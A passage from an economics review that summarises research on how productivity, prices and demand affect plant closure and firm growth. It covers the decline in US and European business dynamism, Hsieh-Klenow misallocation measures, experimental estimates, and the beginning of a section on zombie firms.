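Demand is harder to measure than price. A plant may sell a lot because it is popular or because it is cheap, and a popular plant can raise its price, which hides how strongly customers react to prices. Foster and colleagues needed price differences unrelated to popularity, so they used those that arise because some plants produce more cheaply than others, a technique known as instrumental variables. A simple comparison of concrete plants suggests that a 1 percent higher price goes with only 0.8 percent lower sales. When they used only the price differences that come from efficiency, the fall in sales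 was 5.9 percent. They then measured each plant's demand as the amount it sold beyond what its price would predict.

### What the closed plants lacked

Over the five years between censuses, 19.6 percent of the plants closed, a little over 4 percent a year. The five-year rate ranged from 9 percent for gasoline to 28 percent for processed ice. The table shows how an advantage of one standard deviation (roughly how far plants typically are from the average) changed a plant's chance of closing within five years.

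| Advantage | One standard deviation, in log points | Change in the chance of closing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue productivity | 22 | −1.4 |
| Physical productivity | 26 | −1.0 |
| Physical productivity, comparing plants with the same price | 26 | −1.6 |
| Price, comparing plants with the same physical productivity | 18 | −1.2 |
| Demand | 116 | about −5 |

The effect of physical productivity is still about 1 point when Foster and colleagues compare plants with the same demand. If productivity follows a bell curve, a plant at the 10th percentile has a 21 or 22 percent chance of closing within five years, and one at the 90th has an 18 or 19 percent chance. The corresponding chances for plants at the 10th and 90th percentiles of demand are about 26 and 14 percent.

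Productivity has a larger effect on survival when price is held constant, because more efficient plants tend to charge less, and low prices make survival less likely. A high price may mean that customers like the product, which helps a plant survive, or that its costs are high, which does not. An increase of 10 log points in either efficiency or price, with the other held constant, reduces the chance of closing by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. Competition in these industries apparently selects on how much money a plant earns from its inputs, whether by producing more or by charging more.

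These estimates come from the 2005 working paper. In the version published in 2008, Foster and colleagues likewise conclude that research based on sales had understated the effects of both efficiency and demand on survival. They also note that Eslava and co-authors found consistent results in studies of Colombian plants with price data.

The large effect of demand calls for some caution because demand is measured by how much a plant sells at a given price, which is almost a measure of size. A concrete plant in a growing city scores higher than an equally good one in a small town. Small businesses close more often for many reasons, such as an owner's retirement, so part of the effect may have little to do with what customers want. Foster and colleagues deliberately did not control for size because they see size as a result of efficiency and demand. They acknowledge that the measure may also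 capture local conditions, remaining differences in quality and market power.

### How strongly closure responds to cost

At face value, a plant that is 10 log points less efficient than rivals charging the same price is 0.6 percentage points more likely to close within five years. This probably understates the effect of a permanent cost disadvantage. Reporting errors make some plants look inefficient when they aren't, which weakens the measured link between productivity and closure. Most productivity gaps are also temporary, and an owner who expects to catch up has less reason to close. In these data, 31 percent of a gap in physical productivity remained after five years.

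A rough correction assumes that owners consider the total cost of a disadvantage over time, counting each future year for 10 percent less than the one before. Without reporting errors, a permanent disadvantage would cost 2.9 times as much as a typical one that fades. If errors account for half the variance in measured productivity, the true effect per log point is twice the estimate. But real gaps then last longer than they seem to, so a permanent one costs only 1.8 times as much as a typical one. The combined correction is then 3.6, not very different from 2.9. A permanent disadvantage of 10 log points would therefore raise the five-year chance of closing by about 2 percentage points, for example from 20 to 22 percent.

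The demand estimates provide a check because the profitability index treats extra cost like an equal drop in what customers will pay. If customers will pay 10 log points less for a plant's concrete, the plant sells 59 log points less at a given price, which raises its chance of closing by 2.8 percentage points. For boxes, whose buyers respond less to price, the increase is 1.4 percentage points. Both methods give a small effect, though they use different parts of the data.

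Either way, a plant with a 10 percent cost disadvantage is far more likely to close for some other reason than because of the disadvantage. This is an average, and a disadvantage of that size can close a plant that barely covers its costs but be irrelevant for one with a large profit margin. The estimate also cannot be extended to disadvantages much larger than those in the data. It may not hold today, because the data cover 1977 to 1997, and Decker and colleagues found that the growth of US businesses has become less responsive to productivity since 2000.

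### Why new plants look less efficient than they are

Earlier studies often found that new plants were no more productive than established ones. Economists inferred that newcomers need time to learn, and that this offsets the benefit of their newer equipment. Foster and colleagues find a similar result with the usual sales-based measure, by which new plants are only 0.1 log points ahead. In physical productivity, however, new plants are 1.7 log points ahead. Weighting plants by size widens the difference between the two measures, because large new plants charge several percent less than their established rivals.

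New plants may charge less to attract customers, though Foster and colleagues do not give a reason. At a given price, new plants sold 43 percent less than plants at least 15 years old. Plants that had first appeared in the census five years earlier sold 33 percent less, and those from ten years earlier sold 27 percent less. This pattern suggests that building up demand takes more than a decade, although some of the improvement must come from the closure of plants that never found enough customers. A new plant can therefore be more efficient than its older competitors and still be more likely to close.

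New plants' low prices also distort the growth accounts. Over an average five-year period, productivity in the eleven product groups rose by 5.1 percent. Net entry contributes 0.9 percentage points of this growth (18 percent) when measured with revenue productivity, and 1.3 points (26 percent) with physical productivity. Plants raise their prices as they age, so part of the gain that new plants brought when they opened appears in sales data as later growth at surviving plants.

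This correction may not carry over to other industries, because the averages weight each product by revenue and gasoline accounts for 79 percent of the total. Foster and colleagues also used the two older accounting formulas. Melitz and Polanec showed that these can attribute growth to entry that would have happened anyway. Correcting for prices makes entry more important, while changing the benchmark makes it less important, so the net result can differ between industries.

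### Productivity and the growth of surviving firms

Since most inefficient firms do not close within a few years, competition may affect them mainly by making them shrink. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, tested this using data on 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees. The data run from 2000 to 2007, or from 2001 for Germany, and the American firms are all publicly listed. Dosi and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in firms' yearly sales growth could be explained by their labour productivity relative to other firms in the same industry.

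| Country | Firms | Percent of variation explained by productivity | Percent explained by productivity and fixed differences between firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 19 | 41 |
| Germany | 7,296 | 18 | 65 |
| Britain | 10,428 | 14 | 40 |
| United States | 3,049 | 15 | 52 |

The percentages are for the median industry in each country. Selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States, where markets are supposedly freer, than in France and Germany. It was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms than among large ones.

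Almost all of the explained part comes from changes in productivity rather than its level. In the typical industry, sales growth is about 2 percentage points higher when productivity is 10 percent higher this year, and about 2 points lower when productivity was 10 percent higher last year. If a firm falls 10 percent behind its rivals in productivity and stays there, its growth drops by about 2 points in the year it falls behind. In later years the two effects cancel, and the firm grows about as fast as its rivals.

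Even the effect of productivity changes on growth may not be selection. A firm that loses a large customer sells less and, until it lays people off, produces less per worker. Its growth and productivity fall together, though neither caused the other. Dosi and colleagues recognise that omitting such influences would probably make productivity look more important than it is. On the other hand, their data do not identify closures, so their results leave out any weak firms that competition removed outright.

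Productivity can also have a noticeable effect over time even if it explains little of the variation in growth. Sales growth is erratic from year to year, but luck tends to average out, while the effect of a lasting disadvantage accumulates. Among the French firms, the standard deviation was about 20 percentage points for growth and 50 log points for productivity. If the level of productivity explained only 1 percent of the variation in growth, a firm 50 log points behind would still grow 2 percentage points more slowly each year. After ten years, it would be 18 percent smaller than if it had kept pace. The near-zero estimates for the level of productivity are compatible with an effect of that size, which is slow for such a large disadvantage.

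*Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), an earlier study of Italian and French firms, found that differences in efficiency mainly led to lasting differences in profitability. Growth was at most weakly related to either productivity or profitability. Inefficient firms therefore remained less profitable but lost little market share to more efficient rivals.

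## Long panels: weaker reallocation since 2000

In the United States, the link between a firm's productivity and its growth has weakened. Economists can see this in long panels, data sets that follow the same businesses for decades.

### Fewer jobs change hands

The job reallocation rate is the number of jobs that new and growing establishments create plus the number that closing and shrinking ones destroy, divided by total employment. If a town has 100 bakery workers, and one bakery hires five people while another lays off five, the rate is 10 percent. The rate for US private business outside farming fell from an average of 33.3 percent a year in the 1980s to 27.3 percent from 2000 to 2019, according to Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis's *Declining Responsiveness at the Establishment Level* (2024).

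Start-up rates fell as well. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2014), in *The Secular Decline in Business Dynamism in the U.S.*, describe the drop as marked and as an important part of the wider decline in dynamism. A changing mix of industries cannot explain that wider decline, because employment was moving towards industries with more turnover.

Before 2000, retail accounted for most of the fall in reallocation, and in high-tech industries the rate was rising. After 2000 it fell in every sector. Young firms hire and fire more than old ones, so having fewer start-ups lowers the rate. But Decker and colleagues (2018) attribute only about a quarter of the decline to the ageing of firms, and the rest occurred within age groups.

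### Smaller shocks or weaker responses

Decker and colleagues tested whether reallocation fell because shocks to firms' productivity became smaller or because firms responded less to them, the two explanations that standard models allow. Smaller shocks would make firms more alike and so narrow the gaps in revenue per worker, but weaker responses would widen those gaps, because productive firms would take on fewer of the workers they could use and weak firms would keep more of theirs.

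Decker and colleagues started with the Census Bureau's register of nearly all private employers outside farming, which lists each establishment's employment every year. They linked it to two million yearly records of factories' inputs and output from 1981 to 2010. For other industries, they used firms' revenue per worker from the late 1990s to 2013.

Gaps in TFP between factories stayed level or widened, and gaps in revenue per worker widened inside and outside manufacturing. This is evidence against the idea that reallocation weakened because shocks became smaller. The widening also appears in administrative revenue records, which are unaffected by the growing survey error that Bils and colleagues had suggested as the cause of the widening among factories.

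To measure responsiveness, Decker and colleagues estimated an equation that in simplified form is:

Growth over the next year = (β + δ₁ × t + δ₂ × t²) × TFP + effects of size, location and the business cycle + luck

TFP is the plant's log productivity relative to its industry's mean, and t is the number of years since the panel began. β is responsiveness at the start of the panel, and the two δ terms allow it to rise or fall over time. Plants of firms less than five years old have separate coefficients.

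Growth here is the change in employment between two years divided by the average employment in those years, so it includes closures. A bakery that goes from ten workers to eight has growth of −22 percent, and one that closes has growth of −200 percent.

The table shows how much faster a plant one standard deviation above its industry's mean TFP grew than a plant at the mean, in percentage points a year.

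| Plants of | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young high-tech firms | 13 | 16 | 9 |
| Mature high-tech firms | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Other young firms | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Other mature firms | just over 5 | just over 5 | about half a point less |

One standard deviation of productivity is about 40 log points in high-tech manufacturing and 37 in other manufacturing. In the 2000s, therefore, a productivity advantage of 10 log points meant about 2.3 percentage points more growth a year for a young high-tech plant and 1.3 for a mature plant outside high-tech. Selection weakened most among young firms and in high-tech. It had never been strong among mature firms outside high-tech and changed little there.

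Young high-tech firms did not make up for this by buying machines instead of hiring. Their more productive plants had an equipment investment rate 8 percentage points above average in the 1990s, but only about 3 points above average after 2000. The link between revenue per worker and growth also weakened outside manufacturing.

### How firm the estimates are

The 2020 published version by Decker and colleagues reaches the same conclusion about shocks and responsiveness. It extends the factory data to 2013, and its preferred productivity measure combines efficiency with demand, so its coefficients are not directly comparable with those in the table. The estimated size of the decline in responsiveness depends on the method. In the *Online Appendix for “Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity”*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues report a check that guards against errors in the employment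 figures. It implies that responsiveness fell each year by about 1 percent of its initial level among young firms and 0.6 percent among mature ones. *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) uses other coefficients from the published paper to calculate a fall of 4.1 percent a year in US manufacturing between 2000 and 2013. It also quotes a published estimate for the 2000s, in which a productivity advantage of 10 log points was associated with 0.8 percentage points more growth a year, near the bottom of the range in the 2018 study.

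Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects that the years after 2000 include the Great Recession, which has no counterpart in the earlier years. The 2018 equation partly accounts for this by letting the effect of TFP vary with changes in each state's unemployment. Responsiveness had also begun to fall before 2000 among mature high-tech firms and young firms outside high-tech. But a financial crisis can disrupt hiring in ways that local unemployment doesn't capture, so some of the measured decline may be due to the recession.

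The effect on productivity is even less certain. In the 2018 study, Decker and colleagues calculate that economy-wide productivity in 2013 would have been 5 log points higher if firms had responded as strongly that year as in 1996. In the published version, they call the evidence of a drag on productivity suggestive.

### What the growth lead consists of

A closure counts as growth of −200 percent, so each extra percentage point of closures lowers a group's average growth by about 2 points. Closures could account for much of the lead in the table. Cooper and colleagues find that a factory 10 log points less profitable than its rivals was 0.8 percentage points more likely to close within a year in the 1980s, and 0.6 points more likely in the 2000s. At the later rate, an advantage of 37 log points would lower the yearly chance of closing by about 2 points and so add about 4 points to average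 growth. This estimate is rough because their profitability measure combines efficiency and demand.

The same estimate is several times stronger than Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson's estimate for eleven products, in which a difference of 10 log points changed the chance of closing over five years by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. Differences in industries and measures may explain part of this gap, and timing may explain more. Yearly data record a plant's performance shortly before it closes, when orders may already be falling, while five-year data often record it well before the plant's problems began. If so, part of the yearly estimate reflects plants that were already winding down.

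More productive plants also do not grow faster forever. The equation compares plants with similar numbers of workers, and a productive plant that is still small has room to expand. In the simplest model in the online appendix, hiring and firing cost nothing and employment is proportional to profitability cubed. A firm whose profitability falls permanently by 10 log points relative to its rivals then shrinks by 30 log points, or 26 percent, and afterwards grows as fast as they do. This fits the finding by Dosi and colleagues that sales growth follows changes in productivity rather than its level. On this view, responsiveness determines how quickly a weak firm reaches its smaller size, and its survival then depends on whether it can cover its overheads.

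### Competing explanations

Decker and colleagues think changing the size of a workforce has become harder, but do not identify the cause. Their candidates include dismissal law, occupational licensing and land-use rules. Cooper and colleagues tried to separate higher adjustment costs from three other possibilities: different shocks, less patient owners and greater market power. They fitted a model of factories' hiring decisions to data from the 1980s and the 2000s. When they reset adjustment costs to their 1980s level, the model fitted the later data far worse, and no change in market power could produce the observed fall in responsiveness. The share of factory employment at plants whose workforce changed by less than 2.5 percent in a year also rose from 20 to 24 percent, as one would expect if adjustment costs had risen.

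Other economists give market power a larger role. A firm with little competition can respond to a gain in productivity by widening its profit margin instead of expanding. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger estimate that US markups have risen sharply since the 1980s, especially at the largest firms. Cooper and colleagues reply that the usual way of measuring markups wrongly counts adjustment costs as market power, but they calculate that this error accounts for only about half of the measured rise.

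Akcigit and Ates, in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism*, attribute the decline mainly to slower diffusion of knowledge from leading firms to the rest. They show that patents have become more concentrated among the firms that already hold the most, which suggests that leaders use them to keep rivals from copying. Slower diffusion would also slow conversion, since a firm cannot adopt methods it is unable to copy. The explanation is harder to reconcile with the 2018 study, in which a factory's TFP advantage faded about as fast in recent years as in earlier ones, so leaders were not noticeably more secure.

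Slower population growth can explain some of the drop in start-ups. When the labour force grows slowly, an economy needs fewer new firms to employ new workers. Karahan, Pugsley and Sahin, whose work Decker and colleagues summarise, find that start-up rates rise and fall with the part of labour-force growth that comes from population. They also argue that established firms behave as before, because average growth at each age has not changed. But average growth can stay the same while its link to productivity weakens, and the responsiveness estimates measure that link. Both accounts could therefore be right, with slower population growth reducing entry and something else weakening the link between productivity and growth in existing firms.

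Retail shows that low turnover does not necessarily mean weak selection. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of sales and jobs at firms with a single shop fell from half to a third, almost entirely because of large national chains. The chains' stores are about 30 log points more productive than single-shop firms and open and close at about one fifteenth of their rate. As the chains spread, productivity rose and reallocation fell, because the chains had already displaced weaker shops.

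### The same decline in Europe

Biondi and colleagues looked for the American pattern in 19 European countries. The law prevents anyone from pooling these countries' company records, so national statistical offices and central banks each ran the same code on their own data. The main results cover firms with at least 20 employees, mostly from the early 2000s to about 2020, and leave out entry and exit.

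Job reallocation fell in all 19 countries, by 21 percent on average, compared with 24 percent in the United States between 2000 and 2019. Sales reallocation fell by a similar amount. Employment growth became less responsive to firms' productivity in most countries, although the estimates are statistically clear in only about half of them. In the 2000s, employment grew 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points a year faster at firms with a productivity advantage of 10 log points, depending on the country.

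In Europe, unlike in the United States, shocks also became smaller. In German manufacturing, firms' weaker response to shocks explains about 40 percent of the fall in reallocation, compared with nearly all of it in the United States. The German data include firms' own prices, which allowed Biondi and colleagues to look for causes. German firms increasingly responded to higher productivity by raising their markups, and the more productive ones moved further towards methods that need less labour. Adjustment costs did not contribute, and may even have had the opposite effect.

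This contradicts the American result on market power, but both could be right, because European governments spent these decades making their labour markets more flexible. The German result also shows why employment is an imperfect measure of selection. A firm that expands by automating takes customers from its rivals without adding many workers.

### New businesses since 2020

Applications to start a business in the United States rose sharply from the middle of 2020. The figures count requests to the tax authority for an employer identification number, and many applicants never hire anyone. But Decker and Haltiwanger (2023), in *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic*, found that new employers and new jobs followed, mostly in the industries and places where applications had risen most. Areas with more applications also had more people quitting their jobs, many of them probably to start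 or join a new firm.

Decker (2025), in *What does the pandemic surge in (U.S.) startups mean?*, reports that the business applications most likely to lead to hiring rose 35 percent. New establishments created about 1 million jobs a quarter from mid-2021 to late 2024, up from 850,000 in 2019. New firms created 1.9 million jobs a year between 2022 and 2024, the most since 2007. Retail was an exception because it had many applications, largely for online shops, but few new employers. In the main technology sectors, the number of new sites opened by existing firms rose more than the number opened by new firms.

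Applications have continued to grow. Finney's *Census Bureau Business Formation Statistics* gives monthly averages of 425,000 in 2022, 468,000 in 2025 and 483,000 in the first four months of 2026. O'Trakoun's *Application Accepted* (2026) also describes the boom as continuing, although a colleague at the Richmond Fed had seen signs in January 2025 that it might be ending. Social Explorer, in *Business Formation Figures Show Smaller-Than-Expected Improvement Since 2020* (2026), interprets the same official series less favourably. Decker finds that applications and actual hiring by new firms have recently diverged, which makes applications a weaker guide than they were. He thinks the surge in new employers may be cooling.

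Exit is harder to track because statisticians must wait to see whether a closed business reopens, so Decker had to project exits after 2023 in his 2025 figures. Reallocation also jumped during the pandemic, but by less than it had fallen in previous decades, and the new firms were small. In 2023, Decker and Haltiwanger saw "early hints of a revival of business dynamism" but thought it was too early to call the change lasting. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) found in *The Year in Business Dynamism* that the increase continued in 2024, but it could not yet tell how large the effects would be.

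These figures don't show whether responsiveness has recovered. The US estimates stop in 2013, and a wave of start-ups raises reallocation even if every firm responds to its productivity as before, because young firms grow and fail more often. To detect a recovery, economists would have to link individual firms' productivity since 2020 to their later growth and closure, as Decker and colleagues did for the earlier period.

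## Structural models: frictions that keep resources in weak firms

If nothing slowed firms' responses to productivity, workers and capital would move until an extra dollar's worth of either brought in the same revenue at every firm. Economists can therefore look for frictions in a single year's data by measuring how far an industry is from that point. This requires a structural model, a set of equations for customers' demand and firms' costs, because accounts show the average revenue per unit of input but not the revenue an extra unit would bring in.

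### The Hsieh-Klenow method

The standard model of this kind comes from *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2008). It is essentially Melitz's model without trade, and σ again measures how readily customers switch between plants' varieties of a product. Unless something prevents it, an efficient plant expands and cuts its price until its revenue productivity equals that of every other plant in the industry.

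When a plant's revenue productivity is above the industry average, Hsieh and Klenow infer that something, such as a tax or a lack of credit, is keeping it too small. When it is below average, they infer that something, such as a subsidy, is keeping the plant too large. Their core formula is:

Industry TFP = [Σ (A × R̄ ÷ R)^(σ − 1)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

A is a plant's physical productivity, R is its revenue productivity and R̄ is the industry average of R. If every plant has the same R, the ratio R̄ ÷ R is one and industry TFP is at its maximum. If ln A and ln R are normally distributed, ln TFP falls below its maximum by σ ÷ 2 times the variance of ln R.

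Suppose two bakeries, Bridge and Market, use 150 hours of work in total and no other inputs, and σ is 3. Bridge is twice as efficient as Market but pays half its sales in tax, which Market evades.

| | Bridge | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves per hour | 20 | 10 |
| Hours, with the tax | 50 | 100 |
| Loaves and price, with the tax | 1,000 at $2.00 | 1,000 at $2.00 |
| Revenue per hour, with the tax | $40.00 | $20.00 |
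| Hours, without the tax | 120 | 30 |
| Loaves and price, without the tax | 2,400 at $1.33 | 300 at $2.67 |
| Revenue per hour, without the tax | $26.67 | $26.67 |

With the tax, Bridge keeps $20 of the $40 it takes in per hour, the same as Market earns, so neither owner has a reason to hire the other's workers. Under the formula, removing the tax raises industry TFP from 18.9 to 22.4, or 19 percent. TFP rises less than the number of loaves, which grows by 35 percent, because customers value variety and get fewer of Market's loaves.

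Market loses 70 percent of its working hours when the tax is removed, but it stays open. In this model, inefficient firms survive even without misallocation, though they are smaller, because they have no overhead costs to drive them out. Hsieh and Klenow leave the effect of distortions on entry and exit to later research.

### China, India and the United States

Hsieh and Klenow applied the formula to more than 100,000 Chinese firms a year, about 40,000 Indian plants and more than 160,000 American ones. They had no price data, so they inferred each plant's output from its revenue and an assumed σ of 3.

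| | United States, 1997 | China, 2005 | India, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue productivity, 75th to 25th percentile | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Revenue productivity, 90th to 10th percentile | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| TFP gain from removing all gaps, percent | 43 | 87 | 128 |
| TFP gain from narrowing gaps to the US level, percent | – | 30 | 59 |

The US gaps are wider here than in most census studies, partly because output is measured as value added, which leaves out materials. The last row is the main result. Hsieh and Klenow use the United States as the benchmark without assuming it is efficient, because reporting errors and flaws in the model create apparent gaps even there. Across all years, the gain from moving to US efficiency is 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India. Misallocation on that scale would explain about half of China's shortfall in manufacturing TFP relative to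 the United States and a third of India's.

If σ is 5 rather than 3, the gain from removing all gaps rises from 87 to 184 percent in China and from 128 to 230 percent in India. Correcting for survey error, as Bils and colleagues do, cuts the potential gain by only 20 percent in India, against 60 percent in the United States, so survey error does not explain why India looks worse.

China's potential gain from moving to US efficiency fell from 50 percent in 1998 to 30 percent in 2005, while the state was selling or closing many of its firms. At that pace, half of China's excess misallocation would disappear in roughly eleven years. In India, the potential gain was larger in 1994 than in 1987, despite reforms.

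Weak plants were only slightly more likely than others to close in China, India and the United States. In yearly data, a plant with 63 percent lower revenue productivity was 1.1 percentage points more likely to exit in China and the United States, and 1.9 points more likely in India. By this measure, the link between low productivity and closure was no weaker in China and India than in the United States. But India had far more plants with very low physical productivity, which Hsieh and Klenow consider consistent with policies that help inefficient plants survive.

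### Whether productive firms are larger, and whether plants grow

Bartelsman, Haltiwanger and Scarpetta (2013), in *Cross-Country Differences in Productivity*, doubt that the spread of productivity is the best sign of misallocation. In their model, firms need some overhead labour whatever their size, so revenue productivity differs between firms even without distortions. They prefer the Olley-Pakes covariance between firms' productivity and their share of employment as a measure.

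Using comparable data from eight countries, they found that this covariance averages about 50 log points within US manufacturing industries. Labour productivity in the average US manufacturing industry is therefore about 65 percent higher than it would be if workers were spread across firms at random. In Western Europe the covariance was 20 to 30 log points. In Central and Eastern Europe it was close to zero or negative at the start of the transition from socialism, but it rose substantially during the 1990s. The link between size and productivity can thus strengthen within a decade when an economy's rules change completely.

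Plants also grow more slowly with age in some countries than in others. In the United States, the average 40-year-old plant has more than seven times as many workers as a typical plant no more than five years old, according to Hsieh and Klenow's *The Life-Cycle of Plants in India and Mexico* (2014). Surviving plants in India and Mexico only about double in size over the same ages. The Indian estimate is uncertain, since NBER's summary of an earlier draft reports almost no growth there. Hsieh and Klenow calculate that slow growth could lower manufacturing productivity in the two countries by about 25 percent, because owners who don't expect to expand have less reason to invest in better methods. Slow growth also means that weak Indian plants face few large, efficient rivals. Hsieh and Klenow's 2011 draft adds that most Indian manufacturing workers are in informal plants with fewer than ten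 workers, whereas most American ones are in plants with more than 800.

### The frictions

The Hsieh-Klenow method measures distortions without identifying what they are. *Wedges* (Bergquist, Lashkari and Verhoogen, 2026) reviews studies that look for particular distortions, mostly in developing countries and mostly using experiments or sudden policy changes.

Many rules and taxes fall more heavily on larger firms, which protects small ones. India used to reserve certain products for small and medium-sized producers. When the government removed these restrictions, employment and output grew faster in the districts where small producers of the reserved goods had been most common. Indian firms also come under a set of labour rules when they reach ten workers. Amirapu and Gechter estimate that these rules raise labour costs by 35 percent, based on the scarcity of firms just above that size.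 Their estimate may be too high, because census takers in 2005 had more work to do for firms with ten workers and so had a reason to record nine.

Hsieh and Klenow found that state-owned firms in China had 41 percent lower revenue productivity than private domestic ones, as if subsidies kept them open despite low profits. Between 1998 and 2005, the state's share of firms fell from 29 to 8 percent, and the narrowing gap between state-owned and other firms accounts for 39 percent of the improvement in China's allocation of resources. The gap narrowed partly because the least productive state firms exited, but those that remained also improved considerably. Even so, ownership explains only about 5 percent of the variation in revenue productivity among Chinese firms and less than 1 percent in India. Adding age, size and region raises the share explained to no more than 10 percent in China and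 5 percent in India, so most of the measured distortion remains unexplained.

Capital can stay in weak firms when lenders favour wealth or connections over ability. In Pakistan, firms with a director who stood for election borrowed 45 percent more than others and defaulted 50 percent more often, according to a study that Bergquist and colleagues describe. *Misallocating Misallocation?* (Ghatak and Mookherjee, 2025) summarises research on Spain, where falling interest rates after 1999 brought in capital that went disproportionately to less productive firms with easy access to credit. When India opened some industries to foreign capital, misallocation in those industries fell, most of all in areas with poorly developed banks. Banks can also use cheap credit to keep failing borrowers in business.

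The evidence on firing costs is weaker than Hopenhayn and Rogerson's model might suggest. In India, a firm with 100 or more workers needs the state government's permission to lay anyone off. If the rule were very costly, many firms would stop at 99 workers, but Hsieh and Olken found no cluster of firms at that size. This may be because firms avoid the rule by hiring contract workers, whom it does not cover. After a court ruling in 2001 made contract labour cheaper, large firms used more of it. Bertrand and co-authors estimate that this could explain all of the later narrowing of the gap in value added per worker between large and small plants, which implies that the rule had been holding large plants back.

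Informal firms, which do not register with the government, can undercut more efficient rivals by avoiding taxes and labour rules. Hsieh and Klenow cite a McKinsey study of Brazil, where labour regulation raised supermarkets' costs relative to informal shops, which kept a large market share despite low productivity. Making registration cheaper may not reduce this advantage much. Ulyssea's estimates for Brazil, in the review by Bergquist and colleagues, suggest that more firms would register but many would still not declare all their workers.

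Removing one friction does not always help if others remain. Ghatak and Mookherjee show that taxing larger firms more heavily lowers welfare when taxes are the only distortion, but can raise it when able people without wealth cannot borrow.

### Adjustment costs

A bakery that becomes more productive cannot double its ovens and staff overnight. Until it expands, its revenue productivity will be high, even though no policy limits its growth. Syverson warns that the usual way of calculating TFP from cost shares ignores such adjustment costs.

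Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker argue that adjustment costs produce much of what looks like misallocation. According to Ghatak and Mookherjee, the study covers 40 countries and finds wider gaps between firms in industries where productivity is more volatile. A model with adjustment costs and no other distortion explains 80 to 90 percent of the dispersion across industries and countries.

Hsieh and Klenow had considered adjustment costs and thought they could not explain the difference between countries. Shocks to plants' profitability were about as large in China and India as in the United States, but the standard deviation of revenue productivity was more than 50 percent higher in China and India. American plants also changed their inputs more from year to year, so adjustment costs should have created wider gaps in the United States. In lecture slides, Klenow (2022) adds that much of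 the dispersion is persistent, whereas the gap from a delayed expansion should close once the plant has grown.

Both sides may be partly right, because adjustment costs can create much of the dispersion in every country while something else adds to it in some. David and Venkateswaran tried to separate the causes of dispersion for capital. Differences in markups and technology explained a significant part of it in the US, while distortions related to firms' size or productivity were the main cause in China.

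Bergquist and colleagues argue that productivity gaps caused by adjustment costs are not misallocation, since even a planner maximising welfare would face those costs. This matters more for estimates of how much output a country loses than for how long weak firms last, because a cost of moving workers and machines slows weak firms' decline whether or not anyone could avoid it.

### Prices and costs that do not fit the model

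In the Hsieh-Klenow model, a plant that is 10 log points more efficient than its rivals charges 10 log points less, unless something distorts its decisions. In *Misallocation Measures*, Haltiwanger, Kulick and Syverson show that this way of identifying distortions works in only one theoretical case, which requires strict assumptions about demand and costs. For example, an extra unit must cost the same to make however much the plant produces. According to Ghatak and Mookherjee, evidence from various product markets and countries contradicts these assumptions.

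In Foster and colleagues' study of eleven US products, efficient plants passed on less than half of their advantage in lower prices. Under the Hsieh-Klenow method, the rest would count as a sign that these plants face obstacles, but the plants could instead be taking wider profit margins.

Hsieh and Klenow reply to the version of this objection in which margins rise with plant size. If that were the whole explanation, revenue productivity should rise with size in every country. It rises strongly in India and mostly rises in China, but in the United States it falls slightly, if anything. This supports their claim that the countries differ, but not their estimates of how much output each one loses.

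### Measuring misallocation with experiments

The method also infers the return on an extra unit of input from the average return. Suppose one bakery takes in $2.00 for every dollar it spends and another takes in $1.20, but each would take in $1.10 if it spent one more dollar. Moving inputs between them would gain nothing, although the gap in average returns would look like a large distortion. Experiments can measure the return on extra inputs directly.

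Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2026), in *Misallocation in Firm Production*, studied the lotteries that Ecuador's government uses to award some construction contracts. About 9,000 firms took part in more than 18,000 lotteries, so chance decided which of them had to expand. For every $1,000 of contracts won by luck, a firm's sales rose by $669 over two years and its costs by $583, or $1.15 of sales per dollar of cost. When they let this ratio vary between firms, they estimate an average of $1.13 and a standard deviation of only 12 cents. These estimates imply that misallocation lowers output by 1.6 percent, including the loss from firms using too few inputs overall. If they instead assume constant returns to scale, as Hsieh and Klenow do, the estimated loss rises to 66 percent.

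The contrast is less stark than it looks. The 66 percent comes from an approximation that works well only when returns differ little between firms. An alternative based on logarithms gives 6.9 percent, which is within the main estimate's 95 percent confidence interval. That interval extends up to 26 percent. The study also covers a single industry in which the government is a major customer. Firms there could change size quickly, taking on extra labour and materials within about six months and shedding most of them by the fourteenth month, so adjustment costs were probably small.

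A second experiment found much larger losses. *Using RCTs to Answer Macroeconomic Questions* describes Majerovitz's work with David Hughes on very small businesses in Sri Lanka, where an earlier study had given grants to randomly chosen owners. An extra dollar of capital earned 8 percent a month on average, with a standard deviation across businesses of 9.8 percentage points. Moving capital to where it earns most would raise these businesses' output by 22 percent, compared with 34 percent under the standard Hsieh-Klenow method. The 22 percent counts only differences in returns that could be predicted from earlier characteristics of the owners and businesses, so the true gain may be higher. The standard method's estimate is about one and a half times the experimental one in Sri Lanka and at least four times in Ecuador.

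## Credit records: zombie firms

A lender often decides when a struggling firm closes. A bank can demand repayment, which usually forces a loss-making borrower to close, or it can renew the loan and keep the firm open. Economists call a firm a zombie if its profits do not cover its debt costs for several years and it survives on lenders' forbearance or cheap credit. They use company accounts and loan records to estimate how many such firms there are and how long they last, but the estimates depend heavily on the definition.

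### Three definitions and one bakery chain

Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, looked for listed firms that paid less interest than even the safest borrowers would. For each firm they calculated a minimum:

Minimum interest = short-term prime rate × short-term bank loans + five-year average of the long-term prime rate × long-term bank loans + lowest recent bond rate × bonds

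The prime rate is what banks charge their best customers, and the bond rate is the lowest on any convertible bond issued in the previous five years. A firm that paid less than the minimum counts as a zombie. Caballero and colleagues deliberately left profits and productivity out of the definition. They wanted to test whether zombies make an industry less productive, and a definition based on poor performance would have assumed the answer.

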